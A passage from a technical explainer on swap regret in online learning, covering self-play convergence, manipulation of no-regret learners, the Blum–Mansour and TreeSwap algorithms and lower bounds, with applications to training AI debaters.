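The proof relies on both copies using the same distribution $x_t$ in each round $t$. They draw from it independently, so they both choose action $i$ with probability $x_t[i]^2$. Low swap regret makes their joint history approach a correlated equilibrium. Almost every symmetric zero-sum game has only one, the Nash equilibrium in which both players draw independently from some distribution $y$. Over many rounds, therefore, the average of $x_t[i]$ approaches $y[i]$ and the average of $x_t[i]^2$ approaches $y[i]^2$. The variance of $x_t[i]$ is the average square minus the squared average, so it goes to zero. This means $x_t[i]$ can be far from $y[i]$ in only a vanishing share of rounds. In the run with multiplicative weights, the variance was about 0.009, so each action's probability typically differed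 from one-third by about 0.09.

The result can fail if any one condition is missing:

- **Low swap regret.** Multiplicative weights has low external regret, and it circles in rock-paper-scissors even from identical starts.
- **Identical starts.** Two players who run Blum and Mansour's algorithm from different starting points in the same game don't converge.
- **A symmetric game.** In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. With only two actions, swap regret is at most twice external regret, because the gain from exchanging the actions is the sum of the gains from the two constant rules. Multiplicative weights therefore has no swap regret in the long run, yet its play moves away from the equilibrium.

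Even with all three conditions, the theorem doesn't cover the last round specifically, because an algorithm could play arbitrarily in a vanishing share of rounds without adding noticeable regret. A version from a randomly chosen round is therefore safer than the final one.

Debates don't automatically meet the theorem's conditions. If one debater always speaks first or always defends a given answer, the game is asymmetric. Developers could make it symmetric by assigning the roles at random and having each copy choose a plan for both, but this multiplies the number of actions. This change also tends to create many equilibria, since a player can pair its plans for the two roles in different ways, whereas the theorem assumes there is only one.

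Exact ties between arguments cause the same problem. A debater can usually phrase an argument in many ways that earn the same reward. Treating these versions as one action may restore uniqueness, and the theorem then covers their total probability but not how it is divided among them. If a truth and a falsehood always earn the same reward, the debater could drift between them forever. The theorem also doesn't bound the number of rounds needed, which is a serious gap when there are $2^{300}$ actions.

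Methods that don't minimize swap regret can also produce good individual versions. Cai and colleagues take an algorithm whose average play converges and modify it so that its current play converges. Each player runs the original algorithm in the background and plays the running average of its outputs. Because rewards in a two-player game are linear in the opponent's strategy, a player can compare the rewards from successive rounds, work out the rewards that the opponent's latest background strategy would have produced, and feed them to its own background algorithm.

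With full-information feedback, this method brings play in round $T$ of a zero-sum game to within order $(\log N)/T$ of a Nash equilibrium. For $2^{300}$ actions, $\log N$ is only about 208. With bandit feedback, the error is of order $(N/T)^{1/5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the method needs more rounds than there are actions. Near-equilibrium play in every round also implies low swap regret, since replacing one action with another can't gain much in any round. But the convergence result requires both players to use the method, whereas a no-swap-regret guarantee holds against any opponent.

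### Why the order of events matters

A no-swap-regret learner must also take into account the order of past rounds. Multiplicative weights ignores that order because it uses only each action's total past reward. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that ignores the order of the opponent's past strategies, there are a game and a sequence of play that make its swap regret grow in proportion to $T$.

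Their game has three actions, and the learner earns 1 for matching the opponent and 0 otherwise. Consider a learner that always copies the opponent's most frequent past action:

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second third | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Last third | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The opponent makes the second stretch slightly longer than the others, so that action 2 stays ahead throughout the last stretch. The learner averages about 1/3 per round, as any fixed action would, so its external regret is close to zero. But it plays action 2 almost only when the opponent plays 3. Playing 3 each time it played 2 would raise its average by about 1/3.

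Other order-blind rules with low external regret have the same weakness as the copying rule. Suppose the opponent shuffles a deck with fixed numbers of cards labelled 1, 2 and 3 and plays them in that order. Even a player who remembers every card can barely do better than always guessing the most common label. Paes Leme and colleagues use this fact to show that low external regret forces an order-blind rule to favour the most frequent past action most of the time, on average over long stretches. The opponent can then choose the lengths of its three stretches to exploit this tendency.

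A no-swap-regret learner needs a record of which action it was playing when it received each reward. A debater retrained from scratch on a shuffled pool of its opponent's past arguments would lack this record, so the impossibility result would apply to it.

### Manipulation by an opponent

An opponent who knows how a learner works can exploit the same weakness for profit. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give a game much like this one, where each cell lists the opponent's reward and then the learner's:

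| Opponent's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The benchmark is the opponent's commitment value (or Stackelberg value), which is the most the opponent could average by announcing a fixed mixture of its actions and letting the learner choose a best reply, with ties broken in the opponent's favor. Here it is 0. The opponent wants the learner to play Right against Bottom, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0.

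Now let the opponent play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far. These are the totals each action would have earned:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until about round 550 and then Right until the end. Mid would be better throughout the second half, but its losses from the first half keep its total below Right's. The opponent earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round overall. No fixed action would have earned more than the learner's total of 0, so the learner has no external regret. Its swap regret is 0.45 per round, because replacing Right with Mid would have gained 1 in each of those 450 rounds. Deng and colleagues show that this kind of manipulation works against every mean-based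 learner, including multiplicative weights.

A no-swap-regret learner would not keep playing Right. As Hartline explains, such a learner keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played Right, and in that record Mid does better than Right from the start. The general proof also groups rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has no swap regret, each action $b$ must be a best reply to the mixture the opponent played in the rounds where the learner chose $b$, unless those rounds are a vanishing share of the total. The opponent can't average more than its commitment value against a best reply, so it can't average more than that overall.

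If the learner's swap regret is $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, the opponent may exceed its commitment value by up to $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ depends on the game and can be very large. In one of Hartline's examples, the opponent gains 1 whenever it plays Up and the learner plays Left, but the learner would earn 0.01 more by playing Right. The commitment value is 0, yet a learner with a swap regret of 0.005 can let the opponent average 0.5. Small judge margins caused the same problem in the bound $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

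None of this threatens a purely zero-sum debater. Deng and colleagues prove that in constant-sum games, low external regret is enough to hold the opponent to its commitment value in the long run. This is because the learner does nearly as well as its best reply to the opponent's average play, and whatever the learner earns, the opponent loses. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) likewise finds that in zero-sum games, the learner's external regret caps the opponent's total gain above the value of the game.

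Outside zero-sum games, they prove that finding a nearly optimal manipulation of a mean-based learner is computationally hard in the worst case, unless P = NP. This gives the learner little protection, because the manipulation above requires only one change of action.

For a single learner, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, describe the algorithms that have low external regret and resist manipulation as exactly the no-swap-regret algorithms. (In games with several stages or private information, a related quantity called profile swap regret takes over this role, according to Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*.)

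A third player can manipulate two learners jointly even if each has no swap regret. In an example from Collina and colleagues, both learners want to match the third player's bit, and the third player wants them to disagree. If the third player alternates between 0 and 1, learners running Blum and Mansour's algorithm choose each bit with nearly equal probability and disagree about half the time. If it draws its bits from any fixed distribution, including a fair coin, chance runs of one bit push both learners toward the same choice, so they disagree less often. The advantage from alternating never vanishes, although the proof guarantees only about 0.00001 per round. Two debaters facing a judge with its own goals could be manipulated this way. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent such joint manipulation, but the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The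 researchers also note that learners who share private random numbers can avoid the difficulty, which would be feasible for two copies under one developer's control.

### Training against a copy

For a debater trained against its own copy, the most important problem is that the deployed version may be a poor one. Even with a perfectly zero-sum reward, low external regret allows self-play to cycle indefinitely, and a developer may deploy a version from a bad point in the cycle. Manipulation is a minor concern during training, because the copy follows the same learning rule and isn't designed to steer the debater's learning. It becomes important if the debater keeps learning after deployment, against people or models with other goals. Rewards beyond winning also matter if they depend on both arguments together.

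Self-play of this kind is already in use. In *SPIRAL* (2025), language models trained on zero-sum language games against copies of themselves kept improving, while training against fixed opponents failed. This improvement doesn't establish that such training has low swap regret, and some implementations provide no useful learning signal. GRPO, a common training method for language models, compares the reward of each output with the average of its group. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers scoring each output in both roles of a zero-sum game and putting both scores in one group. An output that earns $r$ in one role earns $-r$ in the other, so the group average is zero and the two updates for each output cancel exactly. Using separate groups for the two roles, or separate copies of the policy, avoids this failure.

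## How can swap regret be bounded without counting the actions?

Before 2023, every known method for achieving low swap regret needed more rounds than there were actions. External regret takes far fewer rounds to reduce. With $N$ actions, multiplicative weights brings it down to $\varepsilon$ in about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The older swap regret methods needed about $N$ times as many because they learned a separate replacement for every action. TreeSwap, which Dagan and colleagues found in 2023, combines learners that work at different speeds, and the number of rounds it needs depends on $N$ only through $\log N$.

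### One adviser for each action

Blum and Mansour run $N$ copies of any algorithm with low external regret. Copy $i$ acts as an adviser on what to play instead of action $i$. Each round goes like this:

1. Adviser $i$ gives a distribution $q_i$, where $q_i[j]$ is the probability with which it recommends $j$ in place of $i$.
2. The learner finds a distribution $x$ with $x[j] = \sum_i x[i]\, q_i[j]$ for every action $j$.
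3. The learner plays $x$ and sees the rewards $f$.
4. Adviser $i$ receives the rewards multiplied by $x[i]$, its share of the responsibility for the round.

If the distributions $q_i$ are the rows of a matrix $Q$, the condition in step 2 is $x = xQ$. This means that $x$ is a stationary distribution of $Q$, which every such matrix has. Drawing an action from $x$ therefore gives the same distribution over actions as drawing an action $i$ from $x$ and playing the replacement that adviser $i$ recommends.

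Take the hard question from the earlier example, where the quotation earns 0.9 and the false answer 0.2, and ignore the short argument. Suppose that the quotation's adviser recommends keeping the quotation with probability 0.7, and the false answer's adviser recommends switching to the quotation with probability 0.2:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (0.4,\ 0.6).$$

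This $x$ is stationary because $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. The learner earns $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$, and the advisers see the following:

| Adviser for | Share of play | Scaled reward of quotation | Scaled reward of false answer | Adviser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.276 |
| False answer | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.204 |

The advisers' earnings add up to 0.48, exactly what the learner earned. The false answer's adviser would have earned 0.54 by always recommending the quotation, so in the next round it recommends the quotation more strongly.

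The proof uses the same equality. Let $R_i$ be adviser $i$'s total external regret over $T$ rounds, and let $\pi$ be any swap function. Adviser $i$ does almost as well as always recommending $\pi(i)$, so

$$\sum_t x_t[i]\, f_t[\pi(i)] \;\le\; \sum_t x_t[i] \sum_j q_{t,i}[j]\, f_t[j] \;+\; R_i .$$

When we add up these inequalities over all $i$, the left side sums to the learner's total reward after applying $\pi$. Because $x_t$ is stationary, the first term on the right sums to the learner's actual total reward. Total swap regret is therefore at most $\sum_i R_i$.

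With multiplicative weights, each $R_i$ is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, so the sum is of order $N\sqrt{T \log N}$. This is the version in Roth's lecture, and it gives an average swap regret of $\varepsilon$ after $4N^2(\ln N)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Blum and Mansour's own analysis saves a factor of $N$, because the advisers can't all be busy at once. Let $W_i = \sum_t x_t[i]$ be the total weight that the learner puts on action $i$, so that the $W_i$ add up to $T$. Some external-regret algorithms have a regret of order only $\sqrt{W_i \log N}$ when their rewards are scaled down in this way. The sum is largest when every $W_i$ equals $T/N$, where it comes to $\sqrt{TN\log N}$. This brings the number of rounds down to order

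$$\frac{N\log N}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Each round also requires work on an $N \times N$ matrix. Peng and Rubinstein estimate that reaching a fixed accuracy takes about $N^3$ steps in total, with roughly $N^2$ steps in each of roughly $N$ rounds.

A cruder method needs the same number of rounds. It treats each of the $N^N$ swap functions as one option and runs an external-regret algorithm over all of them. The number of rounds such an algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of options, and $\log(N^N) = N\log N$. Blum and Mansour asked whether fewer than $N$ rounds could ever be enough.

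### Changing play less often

Suppose that a learner keeps the same distribution $y$ throughout a block $B$ of consecutive rounds. With a swap function $\pi$, it would have earned

$$\sum_i y[i] \sum_{t\in B} f_t[\pi(i)] \;\le\; \max_j \sum_{t\in B} f_t[j].$$

So on that block, no swap function can do better than the best fixed action. A swap function can do better only if the learner's actions give information about when it played them, and they give none when the learner plays the same distribution in every round.

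A learner that rarely changes its play adapts badly. A faster learner can help by competing with the best fixed action in each block, but a swap function can exploit the faster learner's changes within the block. Handling those changes requires a still faster learner, and so on. TreeSwap runs $d$ levels of these learners and plays their average.

The slow learners work because an external-regret algorithm doesn't need to update every round. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* (2007), a textbook chapter by Blum and Mansour, describes a learner that updates once per block, using each action's average reward over the block. The learner's distribution is constant within a block, so only these averages affect its total reward. The usual regret bound therefore applies with the number of blocks in place of the number of rounds. With $K$ blocks, the average external regret is of order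 $\sqrt{(\log N)/K}$, which is larger than the bound for updating every round. Blum and Mansour accept the larger regret to handle bandit feedback. In TreeSwap, the purpose of updating slowly is to limit how much swapping can gain.

### TreeSwap, step by step

Let $M$ be large enough for an external-regret algorithm to reach an average regret of at most $\delta$ in $M$ rounds. The construction uses a tree with $d$ levels of nodes above the leaves. Each of these nodes has $M$ children and its own copy of the external-regret algorithm. The tree has $M^d$ leaves, one per round, so the run lasts $T = M^d$ rounds.

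The root is level 0 and the nodes just above the leaves are level $d-1$. A learner at level $h$ is active for $M^{d-h}$ consecutive rounds. It divides this period into $M$ equal stretches and uses one distribution for each. The root learner therefore changes its distribution only $M-1$ times in the whole run, while the learners just above the leaves change theirs every round.

In each round, the algorithm does the following:

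1. It finds the path from the root to the current leaf. The branches are the digits of $t-1$ in base $M$.
2. If a learner on the path has just finished a stretch, the algorithm gives it the average rewards from that stretch, as if they came from a single round, and the learner produces its next distribution. A learner whose active period is just starting begins without any memory.
3. It plays the average of the $d$ distributions on the path.
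4. It sees the rewards and adds them to the running totals.

With $M=3$ and $d=2$, there are nine rounds. One slow learner changes after rounds 3 and 6, and three fast learners take turns, one for each block of three rounds. The opponent plays as in the previous section's game where the copying rule failed, with three rounds per stretch and a reward of 1 for a match. To keep the example simple, each learner inside TreeSwap follows that copying rule, starting with action 1 and breaking ties in favour of the most recently rewarded action.

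| Round | Opponent | Slow learner | Fast learner | Reward of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (first learner starts) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 (second learner starts) | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 (third learner starts) | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

The total is 5. On its own, the copying rule would have earned 3, and it would have played action 2 only when the opponent played 3, so its swap regret would have been $3/9$. TreeSwap's slow learner also plays action 2 at the wrong time in rounds 7 to 9, but its second fast learner plays action 2 at the right time in rounds 5 and 6. Replacing 2 with 3 everywhere would therefore gain only $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. No other replacement helps, so the swap regret is $0.5/9$, or about 0.06.

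The copying rule doesn't have low external regret in general, so a real implementation would use something like multiplicative weights at every node.

### The proof

The proof compares two sets of averages. Let $R_h$ be the average reward per round that TreeSwap would have earned by playing only the level-$h$ learners' distributions. Let $S_h$ be the average reward per round from playing the best fixed action in each of $M^h$ equal blocks of the run. So $S_0$ uses the best fixed action over the whole run, and $S_d$ uses the best action in every round.

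Each level-$h$ learner is active for exactly one of the $M^h$ blocks and does nearly as well as the best fixed action in that block, so $S_h - R_h \le \delta$.

A level-$h$ learner keeps its distribution constant throughout each of the blocks that define $S_{h+1}$. By the inequality for constant distributions, a swap function can therefore raise the average reward at level $h$ to at most $S_{h+1}$, a gain of at most $S_{h+1} - R_h$.

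TreeSwap plays the average of the $d$ levels, so a swap function's total gain is the average of its gains at each level:

$$\text{swap regret} \;\le\; \frac1d\sum_{h=0}^{d-1}\bigl(S_{h+1}-R_h\bigr) \;=\; \frac1d\sum_{h=0}^{d-1}\bigl(S_h-R_h\bigr) + \frac1d\sum_{h=0}^{d-1}\bigl(S_{h+1}-S_h\bigr).$$

The first sum on the right contributes at most $\delta$. In the second sum everything cancels except $S_d - S_0$, which is at most 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. So

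$$\text{swap regret} \;\le\; \delta + \frac{S_d - S_0}{d} \;\le\; \delta + \frac1d .$$

The cancellation happens because each level competes with the same benchmark that limits swapping one level up. If swapping could gain a lot at level $h$, then the best fixed actions on short blocks must earn much more than those on long blocks. This difference can be large at a few levels, but the differences over all levels add up to at most 1. At the fastest level a swap function can gain a lot, so TreeSwap gives this level only $1/d$ of the play.

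In the trace, $S_0 = 1/3$, $S_1 = S_2 = 1$, $R_0 = 1/3$ and $R_1 = 7/9$. The bound before the last simplifications is $\tfrac12(2/3 + 2/9) = 4/9$, much more than the actual swap regret of $1/18$. The bound is larger because the proof allows a different replacement for each learner and stretch, whereas a real swap function must replace action 1 with the same action whether the slow learner or a fast one chose it.

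The proof covers only regret measured on the distribution $x_t$. Dagan and colleagues note that if regret is measured on the actions drawn from that distribution, about $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are still needed at every accuracy.

If the number of rounds $T$ isn't a power of $M$, some learners stop before their active period ends. For any $T$ between $M^{d-1}$ and $M^d$, Dagan and colleagues prove a bound of $\delta + 3/d$.

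### What replaces the number of actions

In TreeSwap, the number of actions affects only how long a single external-regret learner needs, which determines $M$. TreeSwap has one active learner per time scale, and each learns from every round of its active period. Blum and Mansour's method instead has one adviser per action, and each must learn from only the rounds in which the learner played that action.

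For $N$ actions, multiplicative weights reaches an external regret of order $\varepsilon$ with $M$ of about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$. The term $1/d$ is at most $\varepsilon$ only if there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ levels. The number of rounds is $M^d$, so

$$T = \left(\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$$

rounds are enough. Here $O(1/\varepsilon)$ means at most some constant times $1/\varepsilon$.

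Small gains in accuracy require many more rounds because the number of levels $d$ is an exponent in the length of the run. Each extra level multiplies the number of rounds by $M$, but going from 10 levels to 11 only lowers $1/d$ from 0.1 to 0.091. Going from 10 levels to 20 halves $1/d$ and squares the number of rounds. For a fixed $M$, $1/d$ equals $(\log M)/(\log T)$. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, accordingly describe the regret of these algorithms as just barely vanishing, at a rate of $1/\log T$.

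The rough estimates below compare the two methods. They are based on Peng and Rubinstein's bound of $2\sqrt{(\ln N)/M}$ for the external regret of multiplicative weights, and each entry uses the best number of levels. They assume the same constant for Blum and Mansour's method.

| Swap regret | Blum–Mansour, $N=10^6$ | TreeSwap, $N=10^6$ | Blum–Mansour, $N=10^{100}$ | TreeSwap, $N=10^{100}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
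| 0.5 | $2\times10^{8}$ | $8\times10^{9}$ | $4\times10^{103}$ | $4\times10^{13}$ |
| 0.2 | $1\times10^{9}$ | $2\times10^{28}$ | $2\times10^{104}$ | $3\times10^{35}$ |
| 0.1 | $6\times10^{9}$ | $4\times10^{63}$ | $9\times10^{104}$ | $3\times10^{77}$ |

At a swap regret of 0.5, going from a million actions to $10^{100}$ multiplies TreeSwap's rounds by only about 5,000, but lowering the swap regret from 0.5 to 0.1 with a million actions multiplies them by more than $10^{53}$. The older method is faster in every row for a million actions, so TreeSwap is an improvement only when there are very many actions and the accuracy is coarse. Dagan and colleagues say that $\varepsilon$ must be well above $(\log\log N)/\log N$ for TreeSwap to be an improvement. Ignoring constants, this ratio is about 0.19 for a million actions and 0.02 for $10^{100}$. The lower bounds settle whether a better algorithm could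 avoid the exponential growth in rounds.

Fewer rounds can be enough in some environments, because the bound contains $(S_d - S_0)/d$ and not just $1/d$. If one fixed action is close to the best in nearly every round, $S_d - S_0$ is small and a few levels are enough. In the example with easy and hard questions, the best choice on each question averages 0.95 and the best fixed action averages 0.5, so the difference is 0.45. About half as many levels would then give the same bound, which would reduce the number of rounds needed to roughly its square root.

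Each round takes relatively little computation. The fastest level updates every round, the next level every $M$ rounds, and so on, so there are fewer than two updates per round on average. With multiplicative weights, each update takes time proportional to $N$. To get the average rewards for a stretch, a learner subtracts the running totals at the start from those at the end, so it doesn't need to store every round. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the total computation is proportional to $N$ up to powers of $\log N$, compared with $N^3$ for the older method. But time proportional to $N$ is still too long when there are $2^{300}$ arguments. Handling that many requires an external-regret algorithm that never lists the actions, and TreeSwap accepts any such algorithm.

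### Infinite sets of actions

The bound doesn't involve $N$, so it can hold even with infinitely many actions, as long as some algorithm achieves low external regret. When all rewards are 0 or 1, whether such an algorithm exists depends on the Littlestone dimension.

Suppose each branching point of a binary tree has a possible reward function, with one branch for a reward of 0 and the other for a reward of 1. The Littlestone dimension is the largest depth $L$ for which there is such a tree where, for every one of the $2^L$ paths, some action earns exactly the rewards along that path. It measures how long an environment can keep a learner uncertain about which action is the good one.

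Three cases show how it differs from the number of actions:

- With $N$ actions, the dimension is at most $\log_2 N$, because every path needs a different action.
- If each reward function gives 1 to a single action and 0 to all the others, the dimension is 1, however many actions there are. Once an action has earned 1, no other action fits that history, so the next branching point can't have both outcomes.
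- If an action is a whole number and earns 1 when it is larger than the opponent's number, the dimension is infinite. The environment can ask questions as in a binary search, and for any depth, every sequence of answers fits some number.

Earlier work had shown that an algorithm can reach an external regret of $\varepsilon$ in about $L/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for a class of Littlestone dimension $L$. Using that algorithm inside TreeSwap gives a swap regret of $\varepsilon$ after $(L/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. Blum and Mansour's method can't do this because it would need infinitely many advisers.

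This result also implies that every game with finite Littlestone dimension has an approximate correlated equilibrium. Some infinite games have none. When two players compete to name the larger whole number, each could win almost every time by switching to a large enough number, whatever joint distribution the mediator uses. But they can't both already be winning almost every time, so at least one of them has a lot to gain by switching. Dagan and colleagues prove that if all the players in a game with finite Littlestone dimension run TreeSwap, their joint history is an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium, so one exists for every $\varepsilon$ above zero. They extend the result to rewards between 0 and 1, with the sequential fat-shattering dimension in place of the Littlestone dimension.

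Dagan and colleagues motivate this generality with games in which each player chooses the parameters of a neural network. But their theorem doesn't show that any particular class of networks has a small dimension, and a finite but very large $L$ would still give an enormous number of rounds.

### Games with many moves

An extensive-form game is a game on a tree, where players move in turn and may not see everything that has happened, as in poker. An action here is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation the player can distinguish. A player with 20 such situations and three moves in each has $3^{20}$ plans, or about 3.5 billion.

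Efficient external-regret algorithms for these games avoid listing the plans. A plan's reward depends only on the probability with which it reaches each end point of the game, so the algorithms can store one probability for each combination of a situation and a move, 60 in this example, instead of one for each plan. With $I$ situations and at most $A$ moves in each, their external regret is of order $\sqrt{I(\log A)/T}$. Since there are up to $A^I$ plans and $\log(A^I) = I\log A$, they need the same number of rounds as multiplicative weights over all the plans, but less computation.

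Dagan and colleagues use such an algorithm at every node of TreeSwap, and let every player run it. Each level stores its own list of probabilities, and averaging the $d$ lists is enough to work out the other players' expected rewards. The result is an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium in time of order

$$\left(\frac{I\log A}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(1/\varepsilon)},$$

apart from factors polynomial in the number of players and moves. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, this is polynomial in the size of the game tree. Previous algorithms took exponential time.

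In this equilibrium, the mediator recommends a whole plan at the start, and a player may replace it with any other plan. Researchers had often conjectured that computing such equilibria was intractable, and studied weaker kinds of equilibrium partly for that reason. The conjecture may still hold for high accuracy, because the exponent in the new result grows with $1/\varepsilon$. As of November 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues list the problem as open for extensive-form games when the running time must be polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy.

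A debate with several turns is also a game on a tree, but its tree branches on every possible text. Even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree would be far too slow.

### Peng and Rubinstein's version

Peng and Rubinstein independently found almost the same algorithm, Multi-scale MWU ("multiplicative weights update"). It runs several copies of multiplicative weights in parallel and plays their average. Copy $k$ treats $H^{k-1}$ days as a single "meta day" and restarts after $H$ meta days. This is TreeSwap with $H$ in place of $M$, where a single restarting copy replaces all the learners at each level.

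Their proof doubles the number of copies at each step. Suppose the bound holds for some number of copies on a run of a certain length. To double the number, they divide a much longer run into intervals of that length. The faster half of the copies restarts from scratch in each interval, while the slower half treats each interval as one round. The bound for the faster half subtracts the reward of the best fixed action in each interval, and the bound for the slower half adds the same amount. These terms cancel when the two bounds are averaged, as in the sum over levels.

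The resulting guarantee has explicit constants. The average swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$\left(\frac{16\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{2/\varepsilon}$$

rounds, where $2/\varepsilon$ is the number of copies. The formula spends half of the permitted regret on the external regret of the copies and half on the term $1/d$. This split is convenient but not optimal, which is why the estimates in the table are lower. For example, with $10^{100}$ actions and a swap regret of 0.5, the formula gives about $5\times10^{16}$ rounds instead of $4\times10^{13}$. Both papers' guarantees hold against a strong adaptive adversary.

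The main difference is that Peng and Rubinstein analyse only multiplicative weights, whereas Dagan and colleagues allow any external-regret algorithm. Peng and Rubinstein point out that this generality makes the results on infinite games possible. For extensive-form games, Peng and Rubinstein run multiplicative weights over the full set of plans and show how to do the calculations without listing every plan, while Dagan and colleagues use an existing algorithm. The two papers also prove their lower bounds differently, and Dagan and colleagues give a bandit version of their algorithm.

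Both papers show that players can find an approximate correlated equilibrium while exchanging little information. Each player sends a small sample of actions drawn from their distribution instead of the full distribution over $N$ actions. For a fixed number of players, the total communication is $(\log N)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ bits, compared with about $N$ for earlier methods. In a two-player game, the algorithm also reads only about $N(\log N)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ of the $N^2$ entries in each reward table, whereas finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can require reading nearly all of them. Peng and Rubinstein's result is the first to show that approximate correlated equilibria are easier to find than approximate Nash equilibria in this sense.

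### Using structure in the rewards

TreeSwap makes no assumptions about how the rewards of different actions are related. When this relationship is known, a learner can sometimes avoid both the dependence on $N$ and the exponential dependence on accuracy.

*Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) studies actions that are points on a line. The loss must be convex in the action and can't change too steeply, so nearby actions have similar losses. For example, the action could be a forecaster's reported probability, scored by squared error. Although there are infinitely many actions, the total swap regret over $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so an average swap regret of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The best earlier bound was about $T^{2/3}$ in total, or $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds. Arguments in free text have no comparable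 ordering, since changing one word can turn a winning argument into a losing one.

Buzaglo and colleagues instead assume that a small, unknown set of $r$ actions outperforms all the rest. Their algorithm maintains a list of candidates, adds to it when necessary, and runs a no-swap-regret method such as Blum and Mansour's on the list. They prove that the algorithm only plays actions from this set, and that its total swap regret against all $N$ actions is of order $\sqrt{T r^3\log r}$. With $r = 10$, and if the constant is 1, the bound guarantees average swap regret of at most $\varepsilon = 0.05$ after about 900,000 rounds, whatever the value of $N$.

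For a debater, this would require a few arguments to be better than everything else it could write. If each argument has thousands of equally good paraphrases, $r$ is also in the thousands. The number of rounds grows with $r^3$, so at $r = 1{,}000$ and the same accuracy, about $3\times10^{12}$ rounds are needed.

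## Is the heavy cost in accuracy unavoidable?

A learner that faces an arbitrary environment can't avoid it. When there are more actions than rounds, the number of rounds needed for a swap regret of $\varepsilon$ must grow exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, whatever the algorithm. Someone who knows all the rewards of a game in advance can sometimes compute an accurate correlated equilibrium without learning, but this also appears to be hard for many games with huge sets of strategies.

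### A walk through a binary tree

Dagan and colleagues prove a lower bound by describing an environment in which every learner has high swap regret. The adversary draws all the rewards before the first round and doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm.

In a first version, the actions are the vertices of a binary tree of depth $D$ with $T = 2^D$ leaves, one for each round. In round $t$, the adversary draws one vertex on the path from the root to the $t$-th leaf from the left, gives that action a reward of 1, and gives every other action 0. The chance of drawing the vertex at depth $i$ is proportional to $i+1$, so deeper vertices on the path have a slightly higher expected reward. With $D=2$, the root has a chance of 1/6, the vertex below it 1/3 and the leaf 1/2.

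The learner may know all of this except the draws. It still has no good option:

- A vertex off the path earns nothing.
- The leaf is the likeliest winner, but its chance is only $2/(D+2)$, or 1 in 11 for a tree of depth 20. It can win in only one round, so if it loses that round, a swap function can replace it with the vertex that won.
- Any other vertex on the path pays slightly less than the next vertex down.

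The last point has a gap. Suppose that $D=2$ and the learner plays the root in all four rounds, for an expected total of $4 \times 1/6 = 2/3$. Playing the root's left child instead would also have earned $2 \times 1/3 = 2/3$, since that vertex is on the path only in the first two rounds. No other vertex has a higher expected total. The left child is ahead after the first two rounds, but the learner eliminates this regret by staying with the root in the last two.

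To prevent this, the adversary gives each vertex two actions, an original and a twin. Halfway through a vertex's time on the path, it tosses a coin. On heads, the twin takes over and the original never pays again. On tails, nothing changes. These are the chances of a reward when only the root's coin comes up heads:

| Round | Root | Root's twin | Left child | Right child | Current leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
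| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A learner that played the root in rounds 1 and 2 earned 1/3 on average, while the left child would have earned 2/3. Neither action earns anything from round 3 onwards, so the learner can't make up the difference. It couldn't have avoided the mistake, because the root's coin toss comes after round 2. With probability 1/4, a vertex gives way to its twin but its left child doesn't, so playing any vertex that has a left child carries a substantial risk of permanent regret.

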